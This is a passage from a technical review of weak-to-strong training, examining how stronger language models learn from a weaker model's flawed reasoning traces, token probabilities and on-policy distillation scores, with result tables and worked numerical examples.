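Yuan and colleagues write that the 7-billion-parameter student did better when trained on the incorrect traces than on the full set, but their table shows a lower score for the incorrect traces, 43.8 against 45.6.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a wrong answer, because the correct and incorrect sets contain different problems. Each teacher wrote only one solution per problem, so the incorrect set contains more of the problems that are hard for the teacher. The sets also generally differ in size.

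Even so, the share of wrong answers can't fully explain why some traces hurt. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 70.2% after training only on the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's wrong solutions, but 52.0% after training on all of the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher's solutions, some of which were right. The better teacher's wrong solutions must have contained something useful that the smaller teacher's solutions mostly lacked.

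An earlier experiment, in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024), went badly. It left answers unchecked to imitate a future in which nobody can check them. The researchers fine-tuned weak models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on the reference solutions to half of a set of problems, had them solve the other half, and trained Llama 2 70B on all the solutions the weak models wrote. The weak models scored below the ceiling.

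The smallest weak model, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, scored 25.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The student trained on its solutions scored 29.0%, which closed only 8% of the gap between the weak model and a student trained on reference solutions. On MATH, the student scored 10.0%, below the weak model's 11.6%. Only 644 of the weak model's 6,000 MATH solutions had the right answer, and a student trained on only those 644 scored 15.6%.

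The student scored 56.5% on GSM8K without any fine-tuning when Yang and colleagues put four of the Gemma model's solutions in its prompt. Fine-tuning on thousands of similar solutions cut that score almost in half, so the training must have suppressed an ability the student already had.

This result is compatible with the later gains with Qwen2.5 if solutions help most when they show an approach the student doesn't yet use. Reinforcement learning had taught the small Qwen2.5 teachers, but not their students, to write long solutions. The weak models in the 2024 experiment had learned from reference solutions, whose style Llama 2 70B could pick up from four examples, so the rest of their solutions added little except mistakes. But the experiments also used different models and datasets, so this is only a plausible explanation.

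### Why a flawed solution can still help

A weak model's written solution contains hundreds of tokens, and even an incorrect solution may contain only a few mistakes. The other tokens set up the problem, order the steps and carry out sound calculations. Fine-tuning adds up the gradients from all the solutions. Because the solutions work through problems in a similar way, the gradients for that approach reinforce one another, while those for mistakes that differ between solutions partly cancel. The stronger model can then adopt the approach while its own knowledge still determines most of the individual steps.

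In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a problem asks for the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten sets, each a subset of {1, ..., 10} and each contained in the next. The weak model found the right formula, the sum of (*n* + 1)¹⁰ for *n* from 1 to 10, and worked out the last digit of each term. Its only mistake was taking 5¹⁰ to end in 0 instead of 5, so it answered 0 when the correct answer is 5.

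Before training, the student used the wrong formula, wrote a short Python program it could not run, and made up the output. After training, it laid out the solution as the teacher had, did the arithmetic correctly and got the right answer. Its response grew from 307 tokens to 984.

One example can't show how often students correct their teachers, but students do generally write longer responses after this training. On AMC problems, the 7-billion-parameter student's average response grew from 883 tokens to 1,546 after training on the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's traces, compared with 1,122 after reinforcement learning. The students clearly learned to write at length from their teachers, though length alone doesn't show that the extra text was useful.

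Before these experiments, *Parrot Mind* (2023) proposed that language models generalise on reasoning tasks by learning fixed templates and fitting the content of each problem into them. A direct way to test this idea is to damage either the form or the content of the traces and leave the other intact.

### Damaging the content or the structure

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on a 32-billion-parameter student in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They started with 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size that scored higher than the student on all the tests. The supervisor was therefore not weak in any usual sense, but the experiment shows which parts of a trace a student needs.

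To damage the content, they replaced digits with random ones or removed sentences containing phrases such as "wait" that signal a change of mind. To damage the structure, they had another model divide each trace into steps, then shuffled, deleted or inserted steps. They left the final write-up of the solution intact. In a further variant, they used the same number of traces in which the teacher had reached a wrong answer. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems:

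| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 54.2 |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with "wait" and similar phrases removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the write-up | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

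(The original table prints 56.7 for the student before training, but the four scores beside it average 54.2, which is also the figure elsewhere in the paper.)

Damaging the structure of the solutions lowered the student's scores much more than most damage to their content. Shuffling every step removed nearly all the benefit of training, and deleting or inserting steps left the student worse than before training. Wrong final answers in the solutions lowered the score by only 3.2 points. Three questions on the 30-question AIME competition accounted for 2.5 of those points, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

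Structure here must mean steps that follow from one another. When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps, the student still copied the appearance of careful reasoning. It used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its score fell slightly, to 53.5.

When every digit was random, the student became almost useless, so these results don't fully support the paper's subtitle, which claims that structure matters and content does not. A simple calculation shows why replacing all the digits does so much more harm than replacing 70% of them. Suppose the context makes the original digit certain, and the experimenters replace it 70% of the time with a digit drawn at random from all ten. The original digit then appears 37% of the time and each of the others only 7%, so a student that learns these frequencies still ranks the original digit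 first. If they always replace it, every digit appears 10% of the time and the student learns to write digits at random.

A weak model's mistakes are usually not random in this way. In an example from Yang and colleagues, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has ten. The weak model overlooked "twice" and answered 15 instead of 25. If a model tends to skip such words, many of its solutions will contain the same mistake, and training on more of them will strengthen it, whereas random digits average out. The traces with wrong final answers are a more realistic test than the random digits because the teacher made those mistakes itself, although that teacher outscored its student.

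Models also copy content more readily in some circumstances. *From Harm to Help* (2025) examined worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. When the example shared much of its wording with the new question, models often copied its intermediate steps and sometimes even its conclusion. In one case, the example problem was to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible from the digits 1 to 8, and its solution split the digits into two groups with sums of about 18. The new question used the same digits but was about divisibility by 22. The model reused the two groups and the sum of 18 without accounting for what divisibility by 22 requires. Copying from a prompt differs from learning through fine-tuning, but the result casts doubt on any general rule that models pick up a solution's form and not its content.

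### What a final-answer check can and can't remove

A final-answer check removes solutions that never reach an answer or in which a mistake changes the answer. It keeps solutions in which two mistakes cancel out or a guess happens to be right.

*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini et al., 2024) gives an example of a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. The problem is to find the probability that three dice have a product of 180. The only combination that works is 5, 6 and 6, which can occur in three orders, so the probability is 3/216, or 1/72. The model claimed that the dice must show 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18. Those numbers can occur in six orders, but the model counted only three and so also arrived at 1/72. A student trained on this solution is trained to reproduce both mistakes.

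False statements can also get through the check if the solution never uses them. In the problem about sequences of sets, the weak model wrote that any element of one set must also be in the set before it. In fact, it must be in the set after it. The mistake didn't affect the formula, so if the arithmetic had been correct, the solution would have passed the check despite this error.

The check also discards useful material. It rejects a long, otherwise sound solution for one mistake at the end, and it rejects more solutions to hard problems than to easy ones.

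Bansal and colleagues compared smaller and larger teachers, and measured how often wrong reasoning still reaches a right answer. Generating a token takes compute roughly proportional to a model's size, so the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 can write three solutions with the compute the 27-billion version needs for one. The researchers sampled from both with equal compute and kept only solutions with right answers. At the low compute budget, the smaller model's solutions covered 11% more of the MATH problems and included 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem.

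Among solutions with the right answer, wrong reasoning was also 7% more common in the smaller model's data on MATH and 2% more common on GSM8K. These figures come from the researchers' own ratings of 50 solutions per model, so a single rating shifts the rate by two percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings of 500 solutions showed similar trends.

The 27-billion-parameter model nevertheless learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. Its MATH scores were 5.8% higher at the low budget and 4.3% higher at the high one. The advantage came from the larger number of solutions. When Bansal and colleagues took equal numbers from both models, the smaller model's data gave worse results.

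To check whether the students had picked up the bad reasoning, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate the students' solutions three times and averaged the ratings. Students trained on the smaller model's data reached right answers by wrong reasoning no more often than those trained on the larger model's data. This is encouraging but weak evidence that students don't pick up such flaws, because the two sets of training data differed only modestly, both contained some wrong reasoning, and Gemini could have missed errors.

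The advantage of the smaller model's data also depended on checking the answers. Without this check, more than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models ended in a wrong answer, and the larger model's data was slightly better for training. Using a language model as a judge reduced the share of wrong answers to about 25%, but the larger model's data was still slightly better.

Researchers without an answer key can instead keep only the solutions whose final answers two models agree on. Yang and colleagues had the student solve each problem with four weak solutions in its prompt, and kept the weak model's solution only if the student reached the same final answer. GPT-4o then judged whether each step in a sample of the kept solutions was correct. Among the kept solutions by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on GSM8K, 89.8% had the right final answer but only 72.5% had no errors in their steps,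 so about one in six reached the right answer with a mistake along the way.

Selecting solutions by agreement worked less well on harder problems. For MATH solutions written by the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised the student's score only from 10.0% to 11.0%, whereas selecting by the true answers gave 15.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as supervisor, the student scored lower when trained on the 584 solutions that passed the agreement check than when trained on all 6,000 (12.4% against 14.4%).

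The student can do better by training on its own solutions, selected with a weak model's help, than by training on the weak model's solutions. After two rounds of selection on GSM8K, with the Gemma model as supervisor, the student scored 60.1% after training on solutions that originated with the student, compared with 45.0% for those that originated with the weak model. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

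They then used the weak model's mistakes as examples of what to avoid. The student answered each question ten times, and they treated its most common answer as correct if it appeared at least six times. If the weak model's answer differed, they trained the student to prefer its own solution to the weak model's. This raised one student's GSM8K score from 56.0% to 64.5%. In a similar test with Llama 2 7B as the weak model, training on preference pairs that included its solutions raised the student's score by 3.6 points, while pairs made only from the student's own solutions produced no gain. A weak model's wrong solutions can therefore help the student as counterexamples, even when imitating them would do harm.

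### Making the same mistakes, or just as many

None of these experiments measured whether students repeat their weak model's particular mistakes. Suppose a weak model fails 40 out of 100 test problems and its student fails 20. The student's score is 80%, and the gap recovered is the same, whether it gives the weak model's wrong answer on all 20 or on none.

Ratings of wrong reasoning have the same limitation. Bansal and colleagues found that students trained on different data reasoned wrongly at similar rates, but each student could still have picked up its own teacher's kind of error. Measuring this would require comparing the student's and teacher's answers problem by problem, and a second student with a different teacher, because unrelated models often make the same mistake on a hard problem.

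Scores can also fail to reflect a mistake that has become more likely but isn't yet the student's most likely answer. Both Yang and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues mainly scored students by greedy decoding. If training raised the probability of the weak model's wrong answer from 5% to 30% but the right answer remained the most likely, the greedy score would not change.

All four fine-tuning studies used written solutions without the teacher's token probabilities, so their results can't show whether a student would copy more or fewer of a weak model's flaws if it also had those probabilities. Bansal and colleagues named matching the weak model's logits as a question for later work.

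## What do a weak model's token probabilities add on fixed text?

On human text, a weak model's token probabilities can slightly improve the stronger model if the actual next token keeps most of the weight in the training target, or if training uses the weak model only early on. When the probabilities get all the weight, the stronger model ends up about as bad as the weak one. On text that the weak model wrote, its probabilities can indicate how far the stronger model should trust each word, but the evidence for this comes from one task with very short outputs.

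### Mixing weak probabilities with human text

Lu and Liu trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of educational web text, once with each of 24 teachers. The teachers had 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 or 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. At every position the student minimised a mixture of two losses:

```
loss = (1 − α) · cross-entropy on the actual next token
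       +   α   · forward KL to the teacher's probabilities
```

This is ordinary training when α is 0, and the human text supplies only the prefixes when α is 1. For each teacher, they trained students at six values of α from 0.2 to 1 and compared them with a student trained at α = 0 on the same text in the same order.

They measured the student's perplexity on held-out web text and on 11 other collections (including code, mathematics and court cases), and its accuracy on 15 multiple-choice tests. None of these measures requires the student to generate text. On the multiple-choice tests, the option to which the student gives the highest probability counts as its answer.

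The table shows the relative change at the best α for selected teachers, where positive numbers are improvements. Without a teacher, the student's perplexity on web text was 12.2.

| Teacher's parameters and training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | Web text | Other text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion, 10 billion | 21.2 | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7 billion, 30 billion | 16.3 | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
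| 0.7 billion, 50 billion | 14.9 | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 0.7 billion, 300 billion | 12.5 | +0.9% | +4.4% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion, 10 billion | 16.8 | −1.4% | −1.1% | −0.4% |
| 1.7 billion, 30 billion | 13.1 | +0.5% | +1.5% | +1.4% |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion | 12.1 | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 8 billion, 10 billion | 12.8 | +0.3% | +1.6% | +0.9% |

The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens was smaller than the student, less trained and worse at predicting text, yet it raised the student's accuracy by 1.3%. This is weak evidence, although Lu and Liu call it their most striking case. The 1.3% is a relative gain, and the plain average rose only from 40.1% to 40.3%. Nearly all of the gain comes from three tests (MMLU, ANLI and CommonsenseQA) on which the student does about as well as random guessing. On CommonsenseQA, it rose from 18.9% to 20.6% (guessing gets 20%). On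 ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, where the student does much better than guessing, it lost about two points each. Another model with the same size and training budget as the student but a different random seed averaged 39.9% without a teacher, so a difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance.

The gains on other kinds of text are more convincing. The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher with 50 billion tokens improved perplexity on them by 1.6% on average, while changing only the seed shifted it by about 0.2%. Results on individual collections are noisier. This teacher's largest gain was 6.8%, on a collection of code, but changing the seed shifted perplexity there by 5.5%.

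Weak teachers mostly worked best with a low α. For the 0.7-billion-parameter teachers trained on up to 50 billion tokens, 0.2 was best on all three measures, but it was also the lowest value tried, so the true optimum may be lower. Lu and Liu picked α separately for each kind of evaluation, using the same results they report, which slightly inflates the gains. When they instead picked one α per teacher, the overall pattern held, but three small gains on web text became losses. The 0.7-billion teacher trained on 80 billion tokens went from +0.1% to −1.3%, the one trained on 300 billion from +0.9% to −0.3%, and the 8-billion teacher trained on 10 billion from +0.3% to −0.5%.

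Pure distillation (α = 1) was generally worse than a mixture, and much worse with weak teachers. The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens made the student's perplexity on web text 31.6% worse, which works out at 16.0, compared with 16.3 for the teacher itself. When the teacher was trained on 10 billion tokens, the student's perplexity was about 20.5 and the teacher's 21.2. At 50 billion tokens, they were 14.8 and 14.9. The students had more than twice as many parameters as their teachers but performed only slightly better. Unlike the students in the original weak-to-strong experiments, they had no earlier pretraining, and at α = 1 the teacher's probabilities were their only target.

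The benefit also tends to shrink as the student grows. When both models were trained on 50 billion tokens, the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher lowered an 8-billion-parameter student's perplexity by 3.2% on web text but raised it by 1.4% on other text, and lowered its accuracy by 0.3%.

### Why an inaccurate distribution can help

The mixed loss has the same gradient as cross-entropy against a single blended target, which gives each token *v* the probability

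```
target(v) = (1 − α) · 1[v is the actual next token] + α · w(v|s)
```

Suppose the weak model gives the actual next token a probability of 30% and two other tokens 60% and 10%. With α at 0.2, the blended target gives them 86%, 12% and 2%. The student still learns mainly from the human text, but it also learns which other tokens could have come next.

Each occurrence of a prefix in the training text is followed by only one of its possible next tokens, so that token is a noisy guide to the true probabilities. The weak model's distribution is the same every time the prefix occurs, so mixing it into the training target reduces the noise, but it also moves the target towards the weak model's errors.

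Which effect wins depends on how much text the student has. Suppose people continue a certain prefix with three tokens in the proportions 80%, 10% and 10%, while the weak model gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. The table shows the average squared distance between the blended target and the true proportions, after the student has seen the prefix a given number of times:

| Times seen | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
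|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.238 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.500 |

Even this badly mistaken weak model helps when the student has seen the prefix once. After ten times the same weight does harm, because the human text has averaged out most of its own noise and the weak model's error remains. (In practice a student generalises between similar prefixes, so the relevant count includes those too.)

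Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this trade-off for language models in *A Little Help Goes a Long Way*. In their upper limit on the student's loss, putting more weight on the teacher lowers one term, because the targets vary less, but raises another in proportion to that weight times the average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones. The limit can't guarantee that a given student improves, but it indicates that a weak teacher is most useful on text it already predicts nearly correctly.

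Label smoothing is a crude way to get some of the same effect. It moves a little probability from the actual next token to every other token equally. Lu and Liu argue that distillation does more than this. They sorted tokens by how uncertain a student trained without a teacher was about them. At each teacher's best α, distillation improved perplexity by about 4% to 12% on the most uncertain tokens and by at most about 1% on the easiest. They calculated from a formula that label smoothing should instead help most on easy tokens, but they didn't train a student with it, so the comparison is less decisive than they claim.

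They also checked whether the actual next token was among the ten likeliest predictions of the teacher and of the student trained without a teacher. Both had it about 68% of the time, and neither did about 23% of the time. Where only the teacher had it, distillation improved perplexity by 30% to 40%. Where only the student had it, distillation made perplexity 55% to 65% worse. This fits the student picking up both the teacher's strengths and its errors. But part of the pattern would appear without distillation, because the first group selects tokens that the original student predicted unusually badly and the second selects tokens it predicted unusually well. Almost any other model would do better on the first group and worse on the second.

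At high α, the smallest teacher also drew the student's top ten predictions towards its own, while the two largest teachers barely did so.

### Using the weak model only early in training

A developer can stop using the weak model partway through training if human text gradually makes its help unnecessary. Rawat and colleagues at Google did this in 2024 and called the method SALT. They credit Qin and colleagues with a similar approach in 2022. The weak model, or teacher, had 1.5 billion parameters and the student had 2.8 billion. Both trained on 545 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. The student trained on a mixture of the actual next token and the teacher's probabilities for the first 36,000 of 208,000 steps, then on the text alone.

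| Model | Average on 28 tasks | Next token predicted correctly | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 42.6 | 57.7% | 1.951 |
| Student without a teacher | 47.3 | 59.0% | 1.868 |
| Student with the teacher throughout | 44.4 | 58.5% | 2.071 |
| Student with the teacher early on | 47.9 | 59.1% | 1.863 |

Keeping the teacher throughout training lowered the student's score on the tasks by almost three points, while removing it early raised the score slightly. About 70% of that gain came from one task, LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage. Scores on the other 27 tasks rose by only 0.2 points on average. After further fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, the student that had the teacher early in training scored 34.9%, compared with 31.8% for the one without it.

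The smaller model was weaker than the finished student, but for the whole time it served as the teacher, it was more accurate than a student trained without one. After 36,000 steps, that student predicted 56.7% of next tokens correctly, still below the teacher's 57.7%.

In a summarisation test, the teacher helped the student only on examples the teacher itself handled well. When training stopped using the teacher, the student scored higher than the unaided student on those examples (6.76 against 6.15 on a measure of word overlap) but lower on the hardest ones (0.58 against 0.71). By the end of training, it was still ahead on the easy examples and level on the hard ones. A student that kept its teacher throughout fell behind the unaided student on both.

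Rawat and colleagues gave the teacher two-thirds of the weight, far more than the 0.2 that suited most weak teachers in the later study. They also flattened the teacher's probabilities with the equivalent of a temperature of 4. The student that had the teacher throughout training predicted the right token more often than its teacher but had a worse log perplexity, probably because it had learned from the flattened probabilities to spread its own too widely.

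After 146,000 steps, the student with early help passed the unaided student's final task average. This reduced training compute by about 28%, counting the compute used to run the teacher. The figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, on the grounds that developers often already have a suitable small model.

### Adding confidence scores to weak text

In these pretraining experiments, the student learned from human text as well as from the weak model. Training the student on text the weak model wrote, along with the weak model's token probabilities, would be closer to weak supervision. This is difficult when the models come from different families, because they often split words into tokens differently and their probabilities then can't be matched token by token.

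Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, used whole words as a bridge. The method has three steps:

1. The weak model writes its answer. Multiplying its probabilities for the tokens in a word gives a probability for the word.
2. The student's tokenizer splits the word its own way, and the method divides the word's probability among the new tokens so that their product stays the same. Tokens at positions where the student is less confident get lower probabilities.
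3. The method divides the remaining probability at each position among all the other tokens, in proportion to the student's own probabilities.

Suppose the weak model's tokenizer splits a word into two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so the word's probability is 0.72. The student's tokenizer also splits the word in two, but in a different place. If the student's highest probability is 0.9 at the first position and 0.5 at the second, the formula gives the student's two tokens targets of 0.88 and 0.82, whose product is again 0.72.

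The third step means that this is only partly logit supervision. The weak model contributes its text and one number per word, while the ranking of the alternatives comes from the student. Take a student that gives a wrong token 20%, the right one 70% and a third 10%, and a weak model that writes the wrong one with a probability of 60%. The targets are:

| Format | Wrong | Right | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
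| Weak text alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Weak text with its confidence | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Weak model's full distribution (for example) | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Training on the text alone with ordinary cross-entropy always makes the written token more likely. Training with the confidence score instead lowers the token's probability whenever the student is already more confident in it than the weak model was. This keeps the student from becoming certain of a word that the weak model was unsure about, but it doesn't keep the student from learning a word that the weak model was confidently wrong about.

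Cui and colleagues tested this on a task called slot filling. Given "remind me about my business meeting at 3 and 45 pm", the model must write a short piece of structured text that labels "3 and 45 pm" as a time. Their other two datasets involve only classification. The student was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Its supervisors were five smaller models from different families, with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 correct examples. The supervisors scored 0.651 to 0.680 on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, below the 0.748 scored by a student trained on correct labels.

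The student learned from all five through what the paper calls a Bayesian loss. Instead of one set of probabilities, it predicts a distribution over possible sets, which allows for disagreement between the supervisors. An added term rewards confidence in its own predictions. Averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Target for the student | Score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weak text alone | 0.656 | −0.15 |
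| With a probability for each written token | 0.704 | 0.45 |
| With probabilities for the other tokens too | 0.721 | 0.67 |

Plain text may work about as well as confidence scores if the student trains with an ordinary loss. When the student minimised the average of the ordinary losses on the five supervisors' answers, without the term for its own confidence, it scored 0.716. As the paper writes out that loss, its targets are just the tokens the weak models wrote. The gap to the 0.721 reached with confidence scores is smaller than the variation between runs (0.010 to 0.013). Text alone seemed to make the student worse in the first row, but that may come from combining one-token targets with the Bayesian loss.

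With a single supervisor and no extra confidence term, students recovered between −7% and 40% of the gap, depending on which weak model supervised them.

### Forward or reverse KL for a weak supervisor

A line of theory favours reverse KL, which averages over the student's probabilities, for training on a weak supervisor. It builds on a 2024 proof by Charikar and colleagues that, in regression with squared error, a student trained on a weak model's labels has a lower error than the weak model, by at least the amount the two disagree.

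The proof assumes that the student chooses from a convex set of functions: if it can express two functions, it can also express any weighted average of them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the argument to KL divergence under the same assumption, and gives training only a model's last linear layer as an example that satisfies it. Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters, as Cui and colleagues did, doesn't generally satisfy this assumption.

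*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) compares forward and reverse KL. Its proof starts from the student that best fits the weak model and moves it a small step towards the truth. Since the student already fits as well as it can, the step can't bring it closer to the weak model. With reverse KL, this condition rearranges into a guarantee like Charikar's. With forward KL, a logarithmic term remains, and the proof needs further assumptions. A version of the proof works for reverse cross-entropy, up to an error term, and the paper reports that its experiments agree with the theory.

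Forward KL can work as well as reverse KL even without a proof. Suppose the weak model gives a wrong token 60%, the right one 30% and a third 10%, while the true probabilities are 10%, 80% and 10%. Pretraining restricts the student to distributions in which the right token is at least as likely as the wrong one. The closest it can get to the weak model is 44.7%, 44.7% and 10.5% under reverse KL, and 45%, 45% and 10% under forward KL. The KL divergence from the true probabilities is 0.61 for the weak model and 0.31 for both students.

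The student improves in this example only because it can't express the weak model's mistake. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) covers a wider family of distance measures that includes both directions of KL. Like Burns and colleagues, it concludes that a student that overfits unlimited weak labels ends up performing like the weak model. The guarantee for reverse KL is consistent with this, because the guaranteed improvement shrinks to zero as the disagreement between the student and the weak model does.

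A large language model can usually reproduce a smaller one's mistakes, so a convex set that excludes those mistakes describes the large model poorly. Lu and Liu's students at α = 1 performed almost the same as their weakest teachers, as the convergence result would predict. In practice, early stopping or another source of targets, such as human text, is more likely to protect a student from learning its teacher's mistakes than the direction of the KL divergence is.

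## What happens when the weak model scores text the stronger model wrote?

The stronger model moves towards the weak model's probabilities, so it can get worse at a task if it was already better than the weak model. When the stronger model writes the text, it trains on different prefixes but still has to match the weak model's probabilities. Stopping training early or adjusting it can limit the damage, but the adjustment with the best evidence requires an answer key.

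### How on-policy distillation works

Each round of on-policy distillation has three steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, sampling each token from its own probabilities.
2. The weak model processes that answer and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position. It writes nothing itself.
3. The training program compares the two models' probabilities at each position and adjusts the student to bring them closer together. The updated student then writes new answers for the next round.

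Agarwal and colleagues adapted the method from imitation learning, a field that includes robotics, to reduce the mismatch between training and use. There, a learner acts, an expert labels the right action in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those labels. Their teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had 77 to 800 million. The students had already been fine-tuned on the task, because a teacher's probabilities are of little use on very poor text.

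When a weak model scores a stronger student's text, part of the mismatch moves from the student to the supervisor, which has to score text it would not have written. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 study of on-policy distillation, measured this with a teacher that was the same size as the student but scored higher. They cut off the student's long answers at various points and had the teacher finish them. Accuracy improved by 37 percentage points when the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 when it took over after 16,000. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a teacher that takes over later can change less of the answer. But training also became unstable when the limit on answer length was 10,000 or 15,000 tokens, and in the 15,000-token runs the instability began at the ends of the answers. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best.

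### One token, the top *k* tokens or the whole vocabulary

The comparison in step 3 has three common versions. With *p* for the student's probabilities, *w* for the weak model's and *s* for the prefix, the loss at one position is:

```
sampled token   = log p(y|s) − log w(y|s), where y is the token the student drew
top-k           = reverse KL over the student's k likeliest tokens,
                  after rescaling both models' probabilities to sum to 1
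full vocabulary = reverse KL over every token
```

The sampled-token version is the most common and takes the least compute. Because the student draws *y* from its own probabilities, the loss equals the full reverse KL on average. The negative of the loss, log(*w*/*p*), works as a score, and training makes the drawn token more likely when the score is positive and less likely when it is negative.

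Take the earlier example, in which the weak model gives 60% to a wrong token, 30% to the right one and 10% to a third, while the student gives them 20%, 70% and 10%. The right token scores log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, and the wrong one scores log(0.6/0.2), or about +1.10:

| Token the student draws | How often | Score | Gradient (wrong, right, third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20% | +1.10 | (−0.88, 0.77, 0.11) |
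| Right | 70% | −0.85 | (−0.17, 0.25, −0.08) |
| Third | 10% | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The average is (−0.29, 0.33, −0.04), which is the reverse-KL gradient. None of the draws here makes the right token more likely, whereas three out of ten did when the student trained on text the weak model had written.

Scoring more tokens per position seems to add little. Li and colleagues compared the sampled-token version with the top 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens, and only the top-1 version was clearly worse. It always scores the student's likeliest token, so a small change in the student can switch which token gets the score. Sampling also uses one token per position, but over many draws it covers all the likely ones. (Rescaling a single token gives it 100% under both models and therefore no gradient, so the top-1 runs must have differed somewhat from the definition above.)

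### Why full training leads back to the weak model

A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the full-vocabulary loss is lowest when the student matches the weak model's distribution at every prefix. If the student can represent that distribution, training to completion turns it into a copy of the weak model, so the performance gap recovered is zero. This is true for both forward and reverse KL, wherever the prefixes come from. The sampled-token version has the same minimum on average, while the top-*k* version determines only the relative probabilities of the tokens it scores.

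This ceiling is a bigger problem for a student that already outscores its supervisor, because the ceiling is then below the student's starting point. Yu and colleagues' student started far below its smaller teacher, so copying the teacher would have been a large improvement.

Agarwal and colleagues suggested reverse KL partly for students too small to copy their teachers, because reverse KL lets these students concentrate on a few good outputs. A student larger than its supervisor usually has enough capacity to copy it, so the direction of the KL mainly affects how the student learns to match the supervisor.

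That can still make a large difference early on, because a token's reverse-KL gradient shrinks with the student's probability for it. Strauss, Fowl and Razin prove in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) that the gradient can be close to zero while the two models' predictions still differ greatly. Suppose the student in the example gave the wrong token 0.1%, the right one 98.9% and the third 1%. The gradient for the wrong token would be −0.60 under forward KL but only −0.008 under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore partly protects a confident student from the weak model's errors, at least for a while.

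This scoring slows the learning of useful information in the same way. Strauss and colleagues had students learn programming interfaces that were published after the students' release. The students learned them with forward KL but struggled with reverse KL, because the right tokens were too unlikely at the start.

### Which reasoning flaws get through

The score compares two probabilities and contains no information about whether a step is valid. Some possible cases are:

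| Step in the student's answer | Student's probability | Weak model's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake the weak model makes less often | 30% | 5% | −1.79 |
| A mistake both models make equally often | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| A mistake the weak model makes more often | 20% | 60% | +1.10 |
| A valid step the weak model takes less often | 70% | 30% | −0.85 |

Training on the weak model's scores corrects only the mistakes that the weak model makes less often than the student. It leaves shared mistakes uncorrected and reinforces those that the weak model makes more often. It also discourages valid steps to which the weak model gives a low probability. These may include those that make the student better than the weak model, such as skipping a routine calculation or trying an unusual approach that works.

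A supervisor can't easily introduce a step that the student would never write, because the student only gets scores for tokens it samples. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and higher-scoring teachers. The trained student did much better than the untrained one when each had only a few attempts at a problem. With up to 1,024 attempts, the untrained student nearly caught up, so training had mostly increased how often the student produced solutions it could already find. If the same is true of mistakes, a weak supervisor is more likely to amplify the student's occasional errors than to teach it new ones.

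### Tests in which the student got worse

Feng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek, with a smaller supervisor, JustRL-1.5B. The student started about five points above the supervisor on the 2024 AIME, and on-policy distillation lowered its score to roughly 50%. This led them to transfer only the change that reinforcement learning had made to the weak model, instead of its final probabilities.

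JustRL-1.5B is R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues used the same models in other combinations. The table lists the experiments together, with 2024 AIME scores from Feng and colleagues in brackets. Li and colleagues judged their own results on three sets of competition problems.

| Student | Supervisor | Supervisor compared with student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B (56.7) | JustRL-1.5B (51.3) | Smaller, lower-scoring | Fell to roughly 50 |
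| JustRL-1.5B (51.3) | R1-Distill-1.5B (28.5) | Same size, less trained, lower-scoring | Fell almost exactly to its level before reinforcement learning |
| JustRL-1.5B (51.3) | R1-Distill-7B (56.7) | Larger, slightly higher-scoring | Fell to about the same level |
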